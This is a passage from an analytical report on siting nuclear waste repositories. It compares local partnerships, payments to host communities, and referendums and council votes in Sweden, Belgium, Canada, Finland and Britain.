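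SSM also pointed out that the copper is only one barrier. Its experts had calculated the radiation doses if every canister failed within periods of 100 to 1,000 years. The most exposed people would receive up to about 1 millisievert a year, which is similar to natural background radiation but far above what SSM's risk limit allows. This is probably SSM's most persuasive point for a layperson, because it holds even if SKB is badly wrong about copper, although it relies on SKB and SSM being right about the clay and the rock.

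More evidence arrived just before Östhammar voted. SKB had dug up test packages containing copper that had spent 20 years in hot clay at its underground laboratory. MKG's *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* says the copper showed extensive corrosion and pitting, contrary to the safety case. SSM did not think the test could settle the question, but agreed to check the quality of SKB's work. A local group asked the council to wait for that check. On the municipality's executive board, one member proposed waiting until the government asked for the council's decision, and another proposed agreeing only if SKB met the court's conditions on copper. The board rejected both proposals, and on 13 October the council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7.

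Relying on SSM was reasonable because the council could not have settled an argument between corrosion scientists, but it also meant taking SSM's side against the court, which had given a different answer. A conditional yes would have had little downside for the town, since the government had yet to decide and SSM's check was still under way.

SSM did not change its view after the check, and the government approved the repository on 27 January 2022. Opponents appealed against the environmental permit that followed, but the Supreme Court let it stand in October 2025. In April 2026, SSM was still reviewing SKB's safety report, and SKB planned to start blasting underground in 2027, according to Lokala säkerhetsnämnden's *Protokoll* (2026). Milkas (2025), another group that took part in the licensing, still wants SKB to accept the KTH findings and run a full-scale test with real fuel.

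The critics improved the evidence for the repository, though they did not stop it or change its copper canister. After the court weighed their testimony against SKB's analysis, SKB had to do more experiments and include a neglected process in its calculations. SSM disagreed with the critics, but it says that funding helped groups and municipalities build knowledge and contribute, and that outside questions helped it check its own judgements. The copper claim came from university scientists, and the fund helped pay for organisations that could keep pressing it through years of legal proceedings.

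### Whether expertise changes minds

There is little sign that all this review changed many minds in Östhammar. MKG reports that polls had for years found 70 to 80% of residents in favour, and attributes this partly to jobs and to SKB's support for local sport and culture. The council was almost unanimous when it agreed to drilling in 2001, and 84% of those voting in 2020 approved the repository. The two votes were on different questions, so the drop in support may mean little. By 2020 the municipality described its politicians' knowledge of the subject as very high, and they had better reasons for saying yes than in 2001.

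During SKB's study, 30% of Storuman's voters changed their minds, but the figure does not show whether technical information was the cause.

More experts may not reassure people. In *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (2001), the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued from Swedish surveys that people can trust experts to be honest and still believe that a technology has effects nobody yet knows about. This belief explained perceived risk better than trust did. An independent review can show that SKB calculated correctly, but it can do little to reassure a resident who thinks that science does not know enough about the next 100,000 years. The copper dispute may even have given such residents more reason to worry.

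People can also reject a nuclear waste facility after receiving good information. In 2016 the South Australian government asked a jury of about 350 citizens whether the state should pursue a plan to store and dispose of other countries' spent fuel. The jurors questioned expert witnesses over several weekends, and two-thirds of them rejected the plan under any circumstances. Their reasons included distrust of the government and of the economic forecasts, and Aboriginal people's opposition to the plan. The verdict does not show how many jurors changed their minds, but a better safety case could not have addressed much of their objection.

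## Local partnerships and liaison committees

South Australia's jury disbanded after giving its verdict, but a siting process lasts for years, and the council that must decide at the end also has schools and roads to run. Many programmes therefore set up a standing local body to follow the project from the invitation to the decision. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Partnering for Long-term Management of Radioactive Waste* (2010) covers such arrangements in 13 countries.

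Public meetings are a poor substitute for a standing local body. Boyazis (2006), in *Local partnership in Belgium*, points out that several hundred people in a hall cannot easily discuss a repository in depth. Berggren and Persson add that residents take little interest in nuclear waste until someone identifies a possible site near them. Residents then want to question everything, including matters the experts thought they had settled years ago. A standing body gives them time to learn about the subject, but only some of these bodies can change the project.

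### Designing a repository in Dessel and Mol

Belgium dumped its low-level waste at sea until 1982. Its waste agency, ONDRAF/NIRAS, then tried and failed several times to find the best site on land. In 1998 the government told it to look in existing nuclear areas and in any municipality that volunteered. The agency stopped looking for the best site and set out to design a safe repository for a place that would accept one. This was easier than it would be for spent fuel, because most of the radioactivity in this waste decays within a few hundred years and the repository could be built at the surface.

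*Stakeholder Participation and Voluntary Siting in Radioactive Waste Disposal in Belgium* (Bergmans, 2008) describes three partnerships that four municipalities formed with Belgium's radioactive waste agency. Dessel had STOLA, neighbouring Mol had MONA, and Fleurus and Farciennes, in the French-speaking south, shared PaLoFF. Joining a partnership did not commit a municipality to hosting a disposal facility.

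Each partnership was a non-profit organisation whose members came from the council's political parties and from local business, social, cultural and environmental groups. They sat in a general assembly and an executive committee, and paid coordinators ran the daily work. Other residents could join working groups on subjects such as design, safety, health and local development. The agency, the only outside member, had one vote and a veto over anything it judged technically unfeasible.

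The agency gave each partnership about €250,000 a year for salaries, publicity, site visits, extra studies and experts it chose itself. STOLA hired a professor of hydrogeology to challenge the agency's experts, and MONA hired a civil engineering consultant to go through the drawings. The work took about five years in Dessel and Mol, rather than the two everyone had expected, but the agency paid each partnership only three years' budget because the money had not run out.

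People in both towns worried about the high groundwater. The agency had planned to raise the repository above it. STOLA instead suggested a basement under the repository, where any water that seeped through would collect and staff could check for leaks. The agency agreed. Bergmans says the partnerships won other changes too, but they never rejected the agency's basic design.

The partnerships also set the terms for the repository. It would come with a local development project, and the agency promised not to start building until it could guarantee both. The two towns insisted on staying involved after the site was chosen. Dessel's council also required a communication centre, according to *Dessel*, a page by the Flemish government architect (Vlaams Bouwmeester).

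A partnership could only make a recommendation to the council, which then decided. Dessel and Mol both volunteered. PaLoFF also advised its councils to accept, but the ruling parties in Fleurus feared a fight with the local Greens and refused. Farciennes, one of the poorest municipalities in the country, could not host the repository alone and reluctantly withdrew. It kept the partnership going without the agency to seek other funding for the development projects.

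The government chose Dessel in June 2006. The agency had always said it would not choose between the two towns, but the government demanded a preference, and the agency's director-general recommended Dessel in a confidential note. Many people in Mol felt betrayed, more by the note than by the decision. The towns, the partnerships and the agency took more than a year to negotiate a new agreement.

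Licensing took much longer than the partnerships' work. The agency applied in 2013, the regulator asked for revisions, and the permit came in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Dessel surface repository breaks ground*. Energy Market Price's *Construction begins on Belgian waste disposal facility* (2025) reports that the prime minister laid the foundation stone in September 2025. STOLA, now called STORA, celebrated its 25th anniversary in 2024 (STORA, 2024). STORA and MONA still monitor the project and speak for residents on local nuclear matters, according to *Involvement in society*, a page by the agency's industrial subsidiary, Belgoprocess.

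### Bodies with less say over the design

Oskarshamn kept SKB out of its groups, whereas SKB's managers had sat on the steering committees in Storuman and Malå. Councillors filled most of the places in Oskarshamn's groups, and neighbouring municipalities and local environmental groups also took part. Separate working groups followed subjects such as safety and the plant for sealing the fuel into canisters, and one represented people in Misterhult, the parish where SKB was drilling. The working groups reported to the full council, which could turn their concerns into conditions.

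In Canada, councils that stayed in the NWMO's search set up community liaison committees. Each council appointed its committee's members, who were mostly volunteers, and the NWMO covered the costs. The committees held open meetings where NWMO staff and other speakers explained the project. They could pass residents' concerns to the council, but they did not negotiate. In South Bruce, the council and its staff negotiated with the NWMO, using the municipality's 36 principles.

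French law requires a local information and monitoring committee at Bure, in eastern France, where the waste agency Andra has an underground laboratory and plans a deep repository. The committee has about 90 members, including members of parliament, local politicians, trade unions, farmers and environmental groups. The state and the nuclear companies each pay half its costs. It has hired critics, among them an American institute that found gaps in Andra's research in 2004. But the government does not need local consent to build the repository, so neither the committee nor the councils around Bure can stop it.

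British community partnerships have a wider remit than the Canadian or French committees. Each must include the main local authority, community members and the implementer, Nuclear Waste Services, according to South Copeland GDF Community Partnership's *Who are the Community Partnership?* GDF stands for geological disposal facility, the British term for a repository. A selection panel picks additional members for their skills and local knowledge.

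Minutes from the South Copeland GDF Community Partnership (2026) list its duties. The partnership identifies what residents want to know, monitors their opinions, adjusts the boundaries of the search area, sets priorities for a community fund and chooses the form of the final test of public support. It has no listed role in designing the repository. It advises the council on when to hold the test and whether to withdraw from the siting process, but only the council can withdraw the community, as Lincolnshire's council did in 2025.

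| Body | Who pays | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian partnerships | Waste agency | Help design the repository, set terms, recommend yes or no |
| Oskarshamn's working groups | Nuclear Waste Fund | Question SKB, advise the council |
| Canadian liaison committees | NWMO | Inform residents, pass on concerns |
| Bure committee | State and nuclear companies | Inform residents, commission outside reviews |
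| British partnerships | NWS | Inform residents, direct a community fund, advise on withdrawal |

### Whether members come to think like the implementer

Critics of these bodies say that members gradually adopt the implementer's outlook while opponents stay away. They argue that the council then hears from a small, friendly group and mistakes its views for those of the whole community.

The Belgian record gives this some support. All three partnerships recommended a repository. Most members told interviewers that their partnership was totally independent. Bergmans disagrees, and the members depended on the agency for most of their information. Few experts outside the nuclear industry knew the subject and spoke Dutch, so even a partnership with money to spend had trouble finding one.

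There are other explanations for the three positive answers. Only municipalities that were already interested took part, and the terms were good. The partnerships publicly opposed the agency when they thought it was acting against local interests. Anti-nuclear activists and environmental groups joined in, partly because helping to prepare a proposal did not commit them to supporting it. Bergmans notes that neither town saw a public outcry when its council volunteered, and infers that the partnerships represented residents well. The lack of outcry is weak evidence of that in towns where many people work in the industry. Bergmans was also close to the process, having co-written an earlier paper in *Local Partnerships* (Hooft, Bergmans and colleagues, 2002) with a member of the agency's communications department and the coordinators of both partnerships.

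### The environmental groups leave South Copeland

In South Copeland, on the Cumbrian coast, some members of the partnership grew more suspicious of Nuclear Waste Services (NWS) over time. NWS's *Review of the South Copeland GDF Community Partnership* (2025) traces one quarrel to a question about where the excavated rock would go. NWS seemed not to answer it, and members asked for their own website. They also wanted to commission a study of social impacts without following NWS's procurement rules.

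Millom Town Council voted to leave the partnership in late 2024, complaining that people from outside the town dominated it and were encouraging distrust of the developer. Its complaint about representation had merit, because Millom had only one seat despite having about 7,000 of the area's 8,000 people. NWS then commissioned the review, which called the partnership "dysfunctional". Members spent meetings arguing over old minutes, and almost nobody had talked to young people.

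The reviewer mainly recommended replacing the culture of "holding NWS to account" with partnership working. Members who could not accept the new plan could consider whether to stay. The reviewer was probably right that British policy gives partnerships no explicit duty to scrutinise the developer. But Oskarshamn and Dessel treated scrutiny as a large part of their work, and a resident who joins a partnership might reasonably expect to do some.

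The partnership had two environmental members, Friends of the Lake District and Sustainable Duddon. Friends of the Lake District had lost some goodwill by joining. Birkby (2023), in *"Friends" Go Neutral Over Nuclear Dump*, attacked it for signing a pledge of neutrality and urged other campaigners to press it to withdraw. Both groups attended a meeting in June 2025, according to the minutes (South Copeland GDF Community Partnership, 2025). Neither attended the February 2026 meeting, by which time Millom Town Council had returned.

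In July 2026 the Carlisle News & Star reported that environmental groups had left the partnership. *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026), a summary of the story on an anti-nuclear website, attributes their departure to internal conflict and growing local opposition. It calls the project "discredited", so it may reflect campaigners' views more than the groups' own reasons. The groups were presumably the same two, and their absence in February suggests they had stopped taking part well before the news report.

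This fits only half of the criticism. The partnership has probably become friendlier to NWS now that its sceptical members have left, but those members did not come round to NWS's view. At the February meeting, six people represented councils and the community, and eight worked for NWS. Unless another environmental group joins, Cumberland Council, which holds the right to withdraw, will take advice from a partnership that has none.

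Members who stay can also lack information. In March 2026 the chair of the neighbouring partnership complained that NWS's leaders had raised points about the area's complex geology at an outside meeting without telling the partnership, according to Mid Copeland GDF Community Partnership's *Meeting Briefing* (2026). No members of the public were there to hear this. In June, activists planned to gather outside a meeting of the same partnership and colour in a giant postcard of the coast, according to nuclear-news' *Protest to be held at Calderbridge nuclear waste meeting* (2026).

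### When a local body has changed a project

Co-design needs a plan that is detailed enough to criticise but not yet fixed. The basement at Dessel and the quarrel in South Copeland both began when residents asked a practical question. In Dessel, the agency knew the site and had drawings for a particular kind of building, which it could still change. In South Copeland, NWS had neither a site nor a finished design, so its staff could not answer many of the questions that members kept asking.

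A local partnership or committee also has little influence unless the implementer needs its support. The Belgian agency had failed to find a site without local help, and Dessel and Mol could both refuse to host the repository. Oskarshamn's groups did no design work, but SKB accepted their council's conditions because it needed the council's support. The committee at Bure offered expert criticism but had much less power to make Andra act on it.

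Funding helped most where the local body could choose its own experts. Members also needed to be free to take part without promising to support the result, because otherwise the people most likely to find faults had good reason to stay out. In Mol, one confidential note undid much of the trust built over five years of meetings, which suggests that the implementer must also keep its promises about procedure.

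A local body would have less room to redesign a deep repository than a surface one, because much of a deep repository's safety depends on rock that nobody can change. The body could still influence the surface buildings, the monitoring, the lorry routes and the spoil heaps. In South Copeland, the main concerns residents have raised are spoil heaps, traffic noise and the workforce.

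## Payments to host communities

Dessel asked for a local development project along with its repository, and hosts elsewhere have negotiated for roads, jobs and cash. Implementers make three kinds of payment. Participation payments cover a community's costs while it studies the project. Hosting payments go only to a community that agrees to take the repository and is chosen as the site. Exit payments go to communities that leave the search, either because they refuse or because the implementer picks another site.

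Funding for taking part in the siting process, such as South Bruce's budget for consultants, mostly helps a community choose more freely, but a council loses the money if it withdraws. Japan's grants for early surveys and the US Nuclear Waste Negotiator's study grants raise the same problem. The NWMO at least accepted in its funding agreement with the Municipality of South Bruce (2023) that signing "does not constitute community consent".

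Payments to host communities are meant to make accepting a repository more attractive. A town that refuses loses nothing it already had, but one with few other sources of income may not feel free to refuse. Exit payments make refusal easier, provided that a town that refuses receives as much as one that agrees but never gets a repository.

### What the NWMO offered Ignace and South Bruce

The two Canadian towns, the Township of Ignace and the Municipality of South Bruce, each signed a *Hosting Agreement* in spring 2024, before deciding whether they were willing to host a repository. The amounts below come from those agreements.

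| Outcome | Ignace | South Bruce |
|---|---|---|
| Town refuses | C$6.5 million | C$4 million |
| Town agrees, NWMO chooses the other site | C$9.5 million | C$8 million |
| Town agrees, NWMO chooses its site | C$170 million, plus up to C$10 million | C$418 million |

Each of Ignace's figures includes C$1.5 million for finishing its decision process, whatever the town decided. The NWMO offered another C$500,000 if the town finished by 30 June 2024. Ignace's council declared the town willing on 10 July, and the NWMO paid C$1.5 million in August, according to NWOnewswatch's *NWMO makes milestone payment to First Nation*. The town presumably missed the bonus. A reward for speed is hard to reconcile with a process that is supposed to let communities take the time they need.

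*South Bruce Exits Site Selection Process* (Municipality of South Bruce, 2024) confirms that South Bruce received C$4 million for taking part and another C$4 million for declaring itself willing. A willing town that is not selected bears no more of the burden than a town that refuses, so the second C$4 million rewarded the answer and cannot be compensation for hosting. It probably changed few votes, because the hosting money was so much larger. To a voter who thought South Bruce had an even chance of selection, a yes was worth C$213 million to the municipality on average, though over 138 years, and a no was worth C$4 million. The NWMO could still have avoided this reward by paying C$8 million for either answer. *South Bruce establishing Investment Legacy Fund* (Sarnia News Today, 2025) reported that in March 2025 the council was considering a legacy fund to make the money last.

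The NWMO also paid communities that dropped out earlier. Its *Recognizing communities* lists C$250,000 each for six communities in 2015 and C$700,000 each for three in 2019. White River, which left the search in 2017 but stayed involved as a neighbour, was eligible for C$600,000. The NWMO made these payments after it had stopped considering those areas, so they were more a thank-you than an inducement.

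### The Canadian sums per year and per resident

The totals need careful reading because the two contracts run for different periods. The Township of Ignace told residents in its *Hosting Agreement Summary* that the agreement would last about 172 years and finish when monitoring ends. Under the contract, monitoring ends in 2174, about 151 years after signing. The 172-year figure seems to come from the payment table, which starts in 2023 and includes 20 years of decommissioning after monitoring. Payments to Ignace stop in 2105, though. South Bruce's figure of 138 years is correct, and the NWMO would have paid the municipality throughout that period, including C$750,000 a year during 70 years of monitoring.

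The next table uses 2025 dollars and the 2021 census, which counted 1,206 people in Ignace and 5,880 in South Bruce. The table leaves out Ignace's extra C$10 million.

| | Ignace | South Bruce, if chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Years with payments | 82 (2024–2105) | 138 (2025–2162) |
| Average per year | C$2.1 million | C$3.0 million |
| Total per resident | C$141,000 | C$71,000 |
| Per resident per year | C$1,700 | C$515 |
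| Share of the C$26 billion project | 0.65% | 1.6% |

South Bruce's offer was larger, but Ignace gets about twice as much per resident. Part of the gap in the totals is the C$103.5 million that the NWMO offered South Bruce in place of property tax, because the southern site lies inside the municipality, whereas Revell is outside Ignace's boundary. Neither offer's share of the project's cost shows what all the hosts would receive, since Wabigoon Lake's terms are private.

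About 43% of Ignace's money is due before the first fuel goes underground, and much of it depends on the project's progress. The town gets C$6 million when the regulator licenses construction and another C$6 million when it licenses operation. If a phase starts late, the annual payments shrink after the first year. If the NWMO abandons Revell, Ignace gets at most C$6.6 million, less than the C$8 million exit payment it would have received if the NWMO had chosen South Bruce in 2024. Ignace has promised to support the project, and these terms also give it a financial interest in each approval, which could make its council slower to raise a safety concern.

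Some benefits come as jobs and economic growth rather than payments. The NWMO has bought about 67 acres in Ignace for its Centre of Expertise, where it expects to base dozens of jobs (NWMO, 2025). The Municipality of South Bruce's *Mapping Our Future* (2024) forecast 700 long-term jobs with the NWMO and a near doubling of local economic output. Those forecasts may have mattered more to many residents than the payments to the council.

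### Sweden gives the larger share to the other town

In 2009, before SKB had chosen a site, the company, its owners and the two Swedish finalists agreed on a package for both towns. *Samarbetsavtal angående utvecklingsinsatser i Oskarshamns och Östhammars kommuner* (SKB, 2009) sets a goal of creating SEK 1.5 to 2 billion in "added value", with about 25% for the town that got the repository and 75% for the other. At the upper figure, the share is SEK 500 million for Östhammar, which was selected, and SEK 1.5 billion for Oskarshamn.

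The larger share went to the town without the repository because the parties reasoned that the repository would itself bring development to its host. Both towns evidently saw the project as an asset, since compensation for a burden would have gone mostly to the host. The split also kept money from becoming the main reason to compete, and gave the losing town a reason to stay friendly.

The Swedish total is hard to compare with the Canadian ones because it measures added value, which includes money from third parties and an estimate of what new jobs are worth to the municipality. Projects in the plan included a visitor centre, loan guarantees for local firms and about SEK 150 million towards a new ferry terminal in Oskarshamn. A steering group with three members from SKB and one from each town decides what to fund. If the group is not unanimous, a proposal needs a margin of at least two votes,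 so SKB cannot outvote both towns.

Most of the package still depended on the repository being approved. Oskarshamn was to get about 20% of its share in the first period, and the second period begins only after SKB has all the permits it needs, according to Östhammars kommun's *Inriktning period 2*. Up to SEK 1.2 billion for Oskarshamn therefore depended on the Östhammar council's vote in 2020. Östhammar also had money at stake, as SKB had promised up to SEK 80 million for rebuilding the town's main road if SKB got permission to build at Forsmark, according to its *Faktablad Mervärdesavtalet*.

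In 2003 the two towns said they would not discuss compensation until the safety question was settled. But they agreed to this package two years before SKB applied for a licence and almost nine years before SSM gave its opinion.

### Eurajoki's property tax and its manor

Eurajoki gets most of its nuclear income through property tax. Finnish law lets municipalities tax nuclear facilities, including a repository for spent fuel, at a higher rate than most buildings. In recent years the tax has brought in roughly €20 million a year, mostly from the reactors. Because the rate has a legal ceiling, Posiva could not simply raise its offer to win a vote. The town already had a large nuclear income, which would have continued for decades even if it had refused the repository.

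A separate deal looks more like an inducement. In 1999, the year before the council's vote, Eurajoki and the nuclear companies agreed that Posiva would lease and restore Vuojoki, a manor house that the municipality used as an old people's home. The industry would also help finance a new home. The old people's home was unrelated to any harm from the repository, and the timing was convenient for Posiva. But the municipality gave up the use of the manor in return, so the deal was not simply a gift.

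### The survey at Wolfenschiessen

Economists normally expect an offer of money to increase support. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. They asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository if experts had examined the proposal and parliament had decided to build it there. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) reports that 50.8% said yes.

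They then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident of the host community. The amount varied by respondent, from about US$2,000 to US$6,500 a year. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, and the size of the offer made no significant difference. When they raised the offer for those who had refused it, only one person changed their mind. *Crowding-out* (2013), a Solving for Pattern blog post on the research, reports that acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4% in a second Swiss survey, of 206 residents.

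Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had crowded out public spirit. Many residents would accept the waste as a duty to the country, but not as a sale, which is how they saw it once money was involved. A rival explanation is that a generous offer makes people suspect a greater danger. When the economists asked about this directly, only about 6% of respondents saw such a link.

The finding comes from a hypothetical question, and asking the same people twice may prompt them to notice the money and react against it. Wolfenschiessen's citizens later voted to accept the repository with compensation on offer, but voters in the wider canton blocked it in 1995 and 2002. The question also concerned cash for individuals, which neither Canada nor Sweden offered. Their funding went mainly to municipalities and local projects.

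Later research supports the basic effect, but not as a general rule. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) reviewed the evidence and concluded that payment can weaken or strengthen people's own motivation, depending on the conditions, though Frey was partly reviewing his own theory. In a large randomised experiment on new power lines in Germany, payments to individuals lowered acceptance, and payments to the community had no effect. The researchers could not rule out that personal payments had alerted people to harms they had not considered. *Compensating for Public Harms* (Mansfield et al., 2002) found that people preferred public goods to money as compensation for an unwanted facility.

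This suggests that Canada and Sweden were wise to pay for roads, training and services, though it does not show that the payments won the votes, because neither country has held a comparable vote without them.

### Bribery or fair compensation

Opponents of payments to host communities often call them bribes. A bribe gives someone a reason to neglect a duty, and a council has a duty to judge whether a repository would be safe and good for its residents. An offer of C$170 million to a struggling town like Ignace gives the council a strong reason not to look closely for problems. Poor towns are also the most likely to accept such payments, even if every town gets the same offer.

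The usual reply is that paying nothing would be less fair. The whole country has used the electricity, but the host would take the waste, along with decades of construction, traffic and pressure on housing. Without payment, the host would be subsidising everyone else, and the communities most likely to agree would be the most dutiful or the least able to object.

The reply is convincing for these ordinary burdens but less so for radiation. If the safety case is right, there is almost no radiation harm to compensate, and a new community centre would not make up for the harm if the safety case were wrong. A payment can therefore be fair compensation for disruption, but it should not be a reason to accept a weaker safety case.

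One way to tell compensation from inducement is whether the money depends on a loss. It did in the NWMO's property programme for South Bruce, which would have compensated eligible owners near the site who sold below market value. Ignace's contract is less clear. The town accepted that its payments cover all "reasonably foreseeable impacts" and gave up any claim to more, even if the impacts are larger than expected. Yet only about C$16 million of the C$170 million is specifically for the costs of taking part, and about half of the total is fixed annual operating payments.

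A community is less likely to let a payment affect its judgement of safety if it has an independent assessment before it learns the amount. The Canadian and Swedish towns agreed their terms before a regulator had ruled on safety.

What the town could get without the repository also matters. If hosting nuclear waste is the only way for Ignace to repair its roads or keep its young people, the offer exploits a need that the province could have met anyway. A survey could test how much this need affects residents' support by asking whether they would still accept the repository if the NWMO covered their losses and paid nothing more.

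## Measuring willingness: referendums, council votes and surveys

Once a community knows the terms on offer, it still has to find out whether it agrees to them. In 2024 South Bruce held a binding referendum, while Ignace hired consultants to run a study that ended in a ballot. Östhammar's council made the decision itself in 2020, using SKB's yearly opinion polls to gauge residents' views. These methods measure different things, so in a close case the result can depend on which one is used.

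### What each method can show

A binding referendum gives every eligible voter an equal say and takes the decision away from the council. It shows which side had more voters at the time, but not how strongly they felt or what other terms they might have accepted. An advisory referendum produces the same count but leaves the council free to ignore it. Swedish municipal referendums are all advisory.

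Councillors have more time than most voters to study the project, and they can attach conditions to their approval. But Söderberg asked in the 2002 report for Statens offentliga utredningar whether it is right to assume that a council legitimately represents its residents on an issue as complex as nuclear waste.

A poll reaches people who would never vote, and a pollster can repeat it every year. But answering takes little effort and has no binding effect, so some people answer without much thought. A consultant's study can combine interviews, meetings and a ballot, but the consultants and their client then set rules, such as who may vote, that would otherwise come from election law.

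### The two Canadian results

South Bruce asked its electors whether they were in favour of declaring the municipality "a willing host" for the NWMO's repository. Voting ran from 21 to 28 October 2024 (Simply Voting, *Unofficial Results*, 2024). The official count was 1,604 yes and 1,526 no, with eight declined ballots (Municipality of South Bruce, *Declaration of Results*, 2024). Under Ontario law, the result binds the council if at least half of the electors take part, and 69.3% did.

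The yes side won by 78 votes, so the result would have flipped if 40 yes voters had voted no. Some opponents wanted a recount. *Recount in South Bruce referendum appears unlikely* (Sarnia News Today, 2024) explains that the law allows one only after a tie, or if the council or a court orders it. The council unanimously accepted the result on 12 November, and no member asked for a recount (*South Bruce council unanimously accepts referendum results*, Sarnia News Today, 2024).

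Ignace ran its ballot outside the provincial election rules. According to With Chéla Inc.'s *Ignace Willingness Study Final Report* (2024), the consultants knocked on doors, held a bowling night with free pizza, interviewed 72 people in confidence and offered C$500 prizes to people who registered. Residents and property owners aged 16 or over could vote once the consultants had approved their registration. Of an estimated 1,035 eligible people, 660 registered and 640 voted, over five days in April 2024. The result was 495 yes, 133 no and 12 abstentions. The council made the actual decision in July.

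| | South Bruce | Ignace |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people | 4,525 | About 1,035 |
| Took part | 3,138 | 640 |
| Yes, as a share of those taking part | 51.1% | 77.3% |
| Yes, as a share of all eligible | 35.4% | 47.8% |
| No, as a share of all eligible | 33.7% | 12.9% |
| Did not take part | 30.7% | 38.2% |

Ignace and South Bruce both pass if the test is a simple majority of votes, but only Ignace passes if the threshold is 60% or two-thirds. Both fail if the test is a majority of all eligible voters. In Scotland's 1979 referendum, most voters supported a devolved assembly, but the proposal failed because the law required yes votes from 40% of the whole electorate. Ignace would have met that requirement, but South Bruce would not.

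A rule based on the whole electorate in effect counts non-voters as opponents, which hides how different these two results were. For the no side to win, about 96% of non-voters in Ignace would have had to vote no, compared with 53% in South Bruce. Ignace's result is therefore solid evidence of majority support for what its ballot asked, while South Bruce's shows a community that was almost evenly split.

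Under Ontario's turnout rule, opponents in South Bruce could have kept the referendum from binding the council by staying at home. If 876 of the no voters had done so, turnout would have dropped just below half, and the yes side's lead of 1,604 to 650 would not have been binding. Such a boycott would have made sense only if opponents trusted the council to refuse the repository, and the council had already signed a hosting agreement.

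Changing who could vote might also have changed the outcome. If another 1,000 people from neighbouring municipalities had voted in South Bruce, a 54% no vote among them would have been enough to reject the repository. In Ignace, just over 68% of 1,000 neighbours would have had to vote no. But Dryden, with about 7,400 residents, could have outvoted Ignace on its own in a joint vote. At the consultants' first event, visitors from Dryden and Thunder Bay told them they were disappointed to have no part in the study.

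### What the ballot asked

Ignace's 77% and South Bruce's 51% are not quite comparable because the questions were different. Ignace residents voted on whether they supported "continuing the process" of potentially siting the repository nearby. A resident who wanted more studies before deciding could vote yes. The council then used the result to declare the town a willing host.

Most voters probably understood what was at stake, since the town had signed its hosting agreement with the NWMO the month before. A direct question about hosting might still have drawn fewer yes votes, though the ballot gives no way to estimate how many. In Wolfenschiessen, adding an offer of money to the question halved acceptance, so wording can shift the result by far more than the 2.5 points that separated the two sides in South Bruce.

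The consultants in Ignace also asked people whether they felt ready and informed enough to decide. Of the 660 who registered, 594 said yes. Another 34 said they were not ready, and 33 of those voted anyway. The answers measure confidence rather than knowledge, but they are some evidence that few voters felt rushed.

Whoever writes the question can influence the result. South Bruce's council and Ignace's consultants wrote the questions while working for towns that stood to receive money if the answer was yes. An electoral commission, or a small panel of supporters and opponents, could approve the wording at little cost.

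### Council votes and local referendums in Sweden and Finland

| Place | Who voted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storuman, 1995 | Residents, advisory | About 28% yes, 71% no |
| Malå, 1997 | Residents, advisory | About 44% yes, 54% no |
| Eurajoki, 2000 | Council | 20 yes, 7 no |
| Östhammar, 2020 | Council | 38 yes, 7 no, 3 abstained |

Storuman and Malå voted only on whether SKB could continue its search there, much as Ignace did. Bråkenhielm notes that both councils followed the result and refused further investigations. Many voters seem to have treated the early question as the final one. That was sensible enough if they had already decided against a repository, because withdrawing gets harder as a project advances.

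Eurajoki's council agreed to the repository by 20 votes to 7, without a local referendum. Surveys from around that time found that about 60% of residents supported it, provided the authorities found it safe. A majority of both the council and residents were therefore in favour, but support was higher in the council. Oskarshamn's council approved its canister-sealing plant on 11 June 2018.

Östhammar came close to holding a local referendum on the repository. The parties that ran the council had supported one, according to Östhammar Municipality (2018), and the council scheduled it for 4 March 2018. In January the Land and Environment Court published its doubts about the copper canister, and the municipality called the vote off. The executive board reconsidered a referendum in March 2020. Östhammar Municipality's *Sammanträdesprotokoll* (2020), the minutes of the board's meeting, gives an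 estimated cost of up to SEK 1 million, about a seventh of what the Nuclear Waste Fund had paid the municipality in 2018. The board sent the council two options, one for a referendum and one against. In June the council decided not to hold one.

Cancelling the 2018 referendum was reasonable, because residents would have voted six weeks after a court had questioned the central safety barrier. The council's decision not to hold one later is harder to explain. Polls suggested that residents would have voted yes, and a referendum would have shown whether that support survived a campaign. In the end, 79% of the councillors present voted for the repository, close to the 82% support in that year's poll, so there is little reason to think the council overrode its voters.

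### The polls near the sites

SKB commissions the Swedish polls itself. Synovate used to carry them out, but in spring 2018 Novus conducted 800 telephone interviews with residents about the plans to build a repository at Forsmark. In Östhammar, 77% said they were "completely in favour" or "in favour", according to SKB's *Large majority in favour of a nuclear fuel repository in Forsmark*. In Oskarshamn, 79% supported the canister plant. If Novus split the interviews evenly between the towns, the margin of error for each would be about 4 points, too small to cast doubt on either majority.

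Support in Östhammar rose to 82% in 2020, according to *Sweden*, a news item from IOM3, a British professional body for materials and mining. *Östhammar and the Repository*, by Östhammar's mayor, Sjöberg (2024), gives figures of 86% and 90% for citizens' views but omits the questions behind them, so they may not come from the same survey series.

A poll that the implementer pays for deserves some suspicion, but even MKG, one of the critics, accepted that local support was high. In 2018, 76% of respondents in Östhammar had high confidence in SKB, and almost the same share supported the repository. We can't tell from the published totals whether these were the same people. If they were, support could fall quickly after a scandal at the company.

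In Finland the usual source is the Energy Attitudes survey, commissioned by the industry association Finnish Energy. In the press release for its 2025 annual report, Posiva (2026) cites the survey as evidence that general acceptance of spent fuel disposal "has remained at a high level", but gives no percentage. The survey covers the whole country, and most Finns will never live near the repository, so their approval is evidence about national politics but only weak evidence about opinion in Eurajoki.

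### When to ask, and whether to ask again

Östhammar's council voted before the government had asked for its answer. Jacob Spangenberg, then mayor, said in Östhammar Municipality's *Östhammars kommun säger ja till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle i Forsmark* that the town had the material it needed to decide. The law did not stop a council from deciding early, but doing so gave the town no advantage, and some members wanted to wait.

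Swedish councils may have to decide much earlier. A government inquiry has proposed moving the municipal veto to a new decision in principle before the full licensing review, as Östhammar Municipality explains in its comments on the proposal. This order would resemble Finland's. An early vote avoids years of work on a site that the community will refuse, but residents or councillors must then decide before the regulator has finished checking the safety case.

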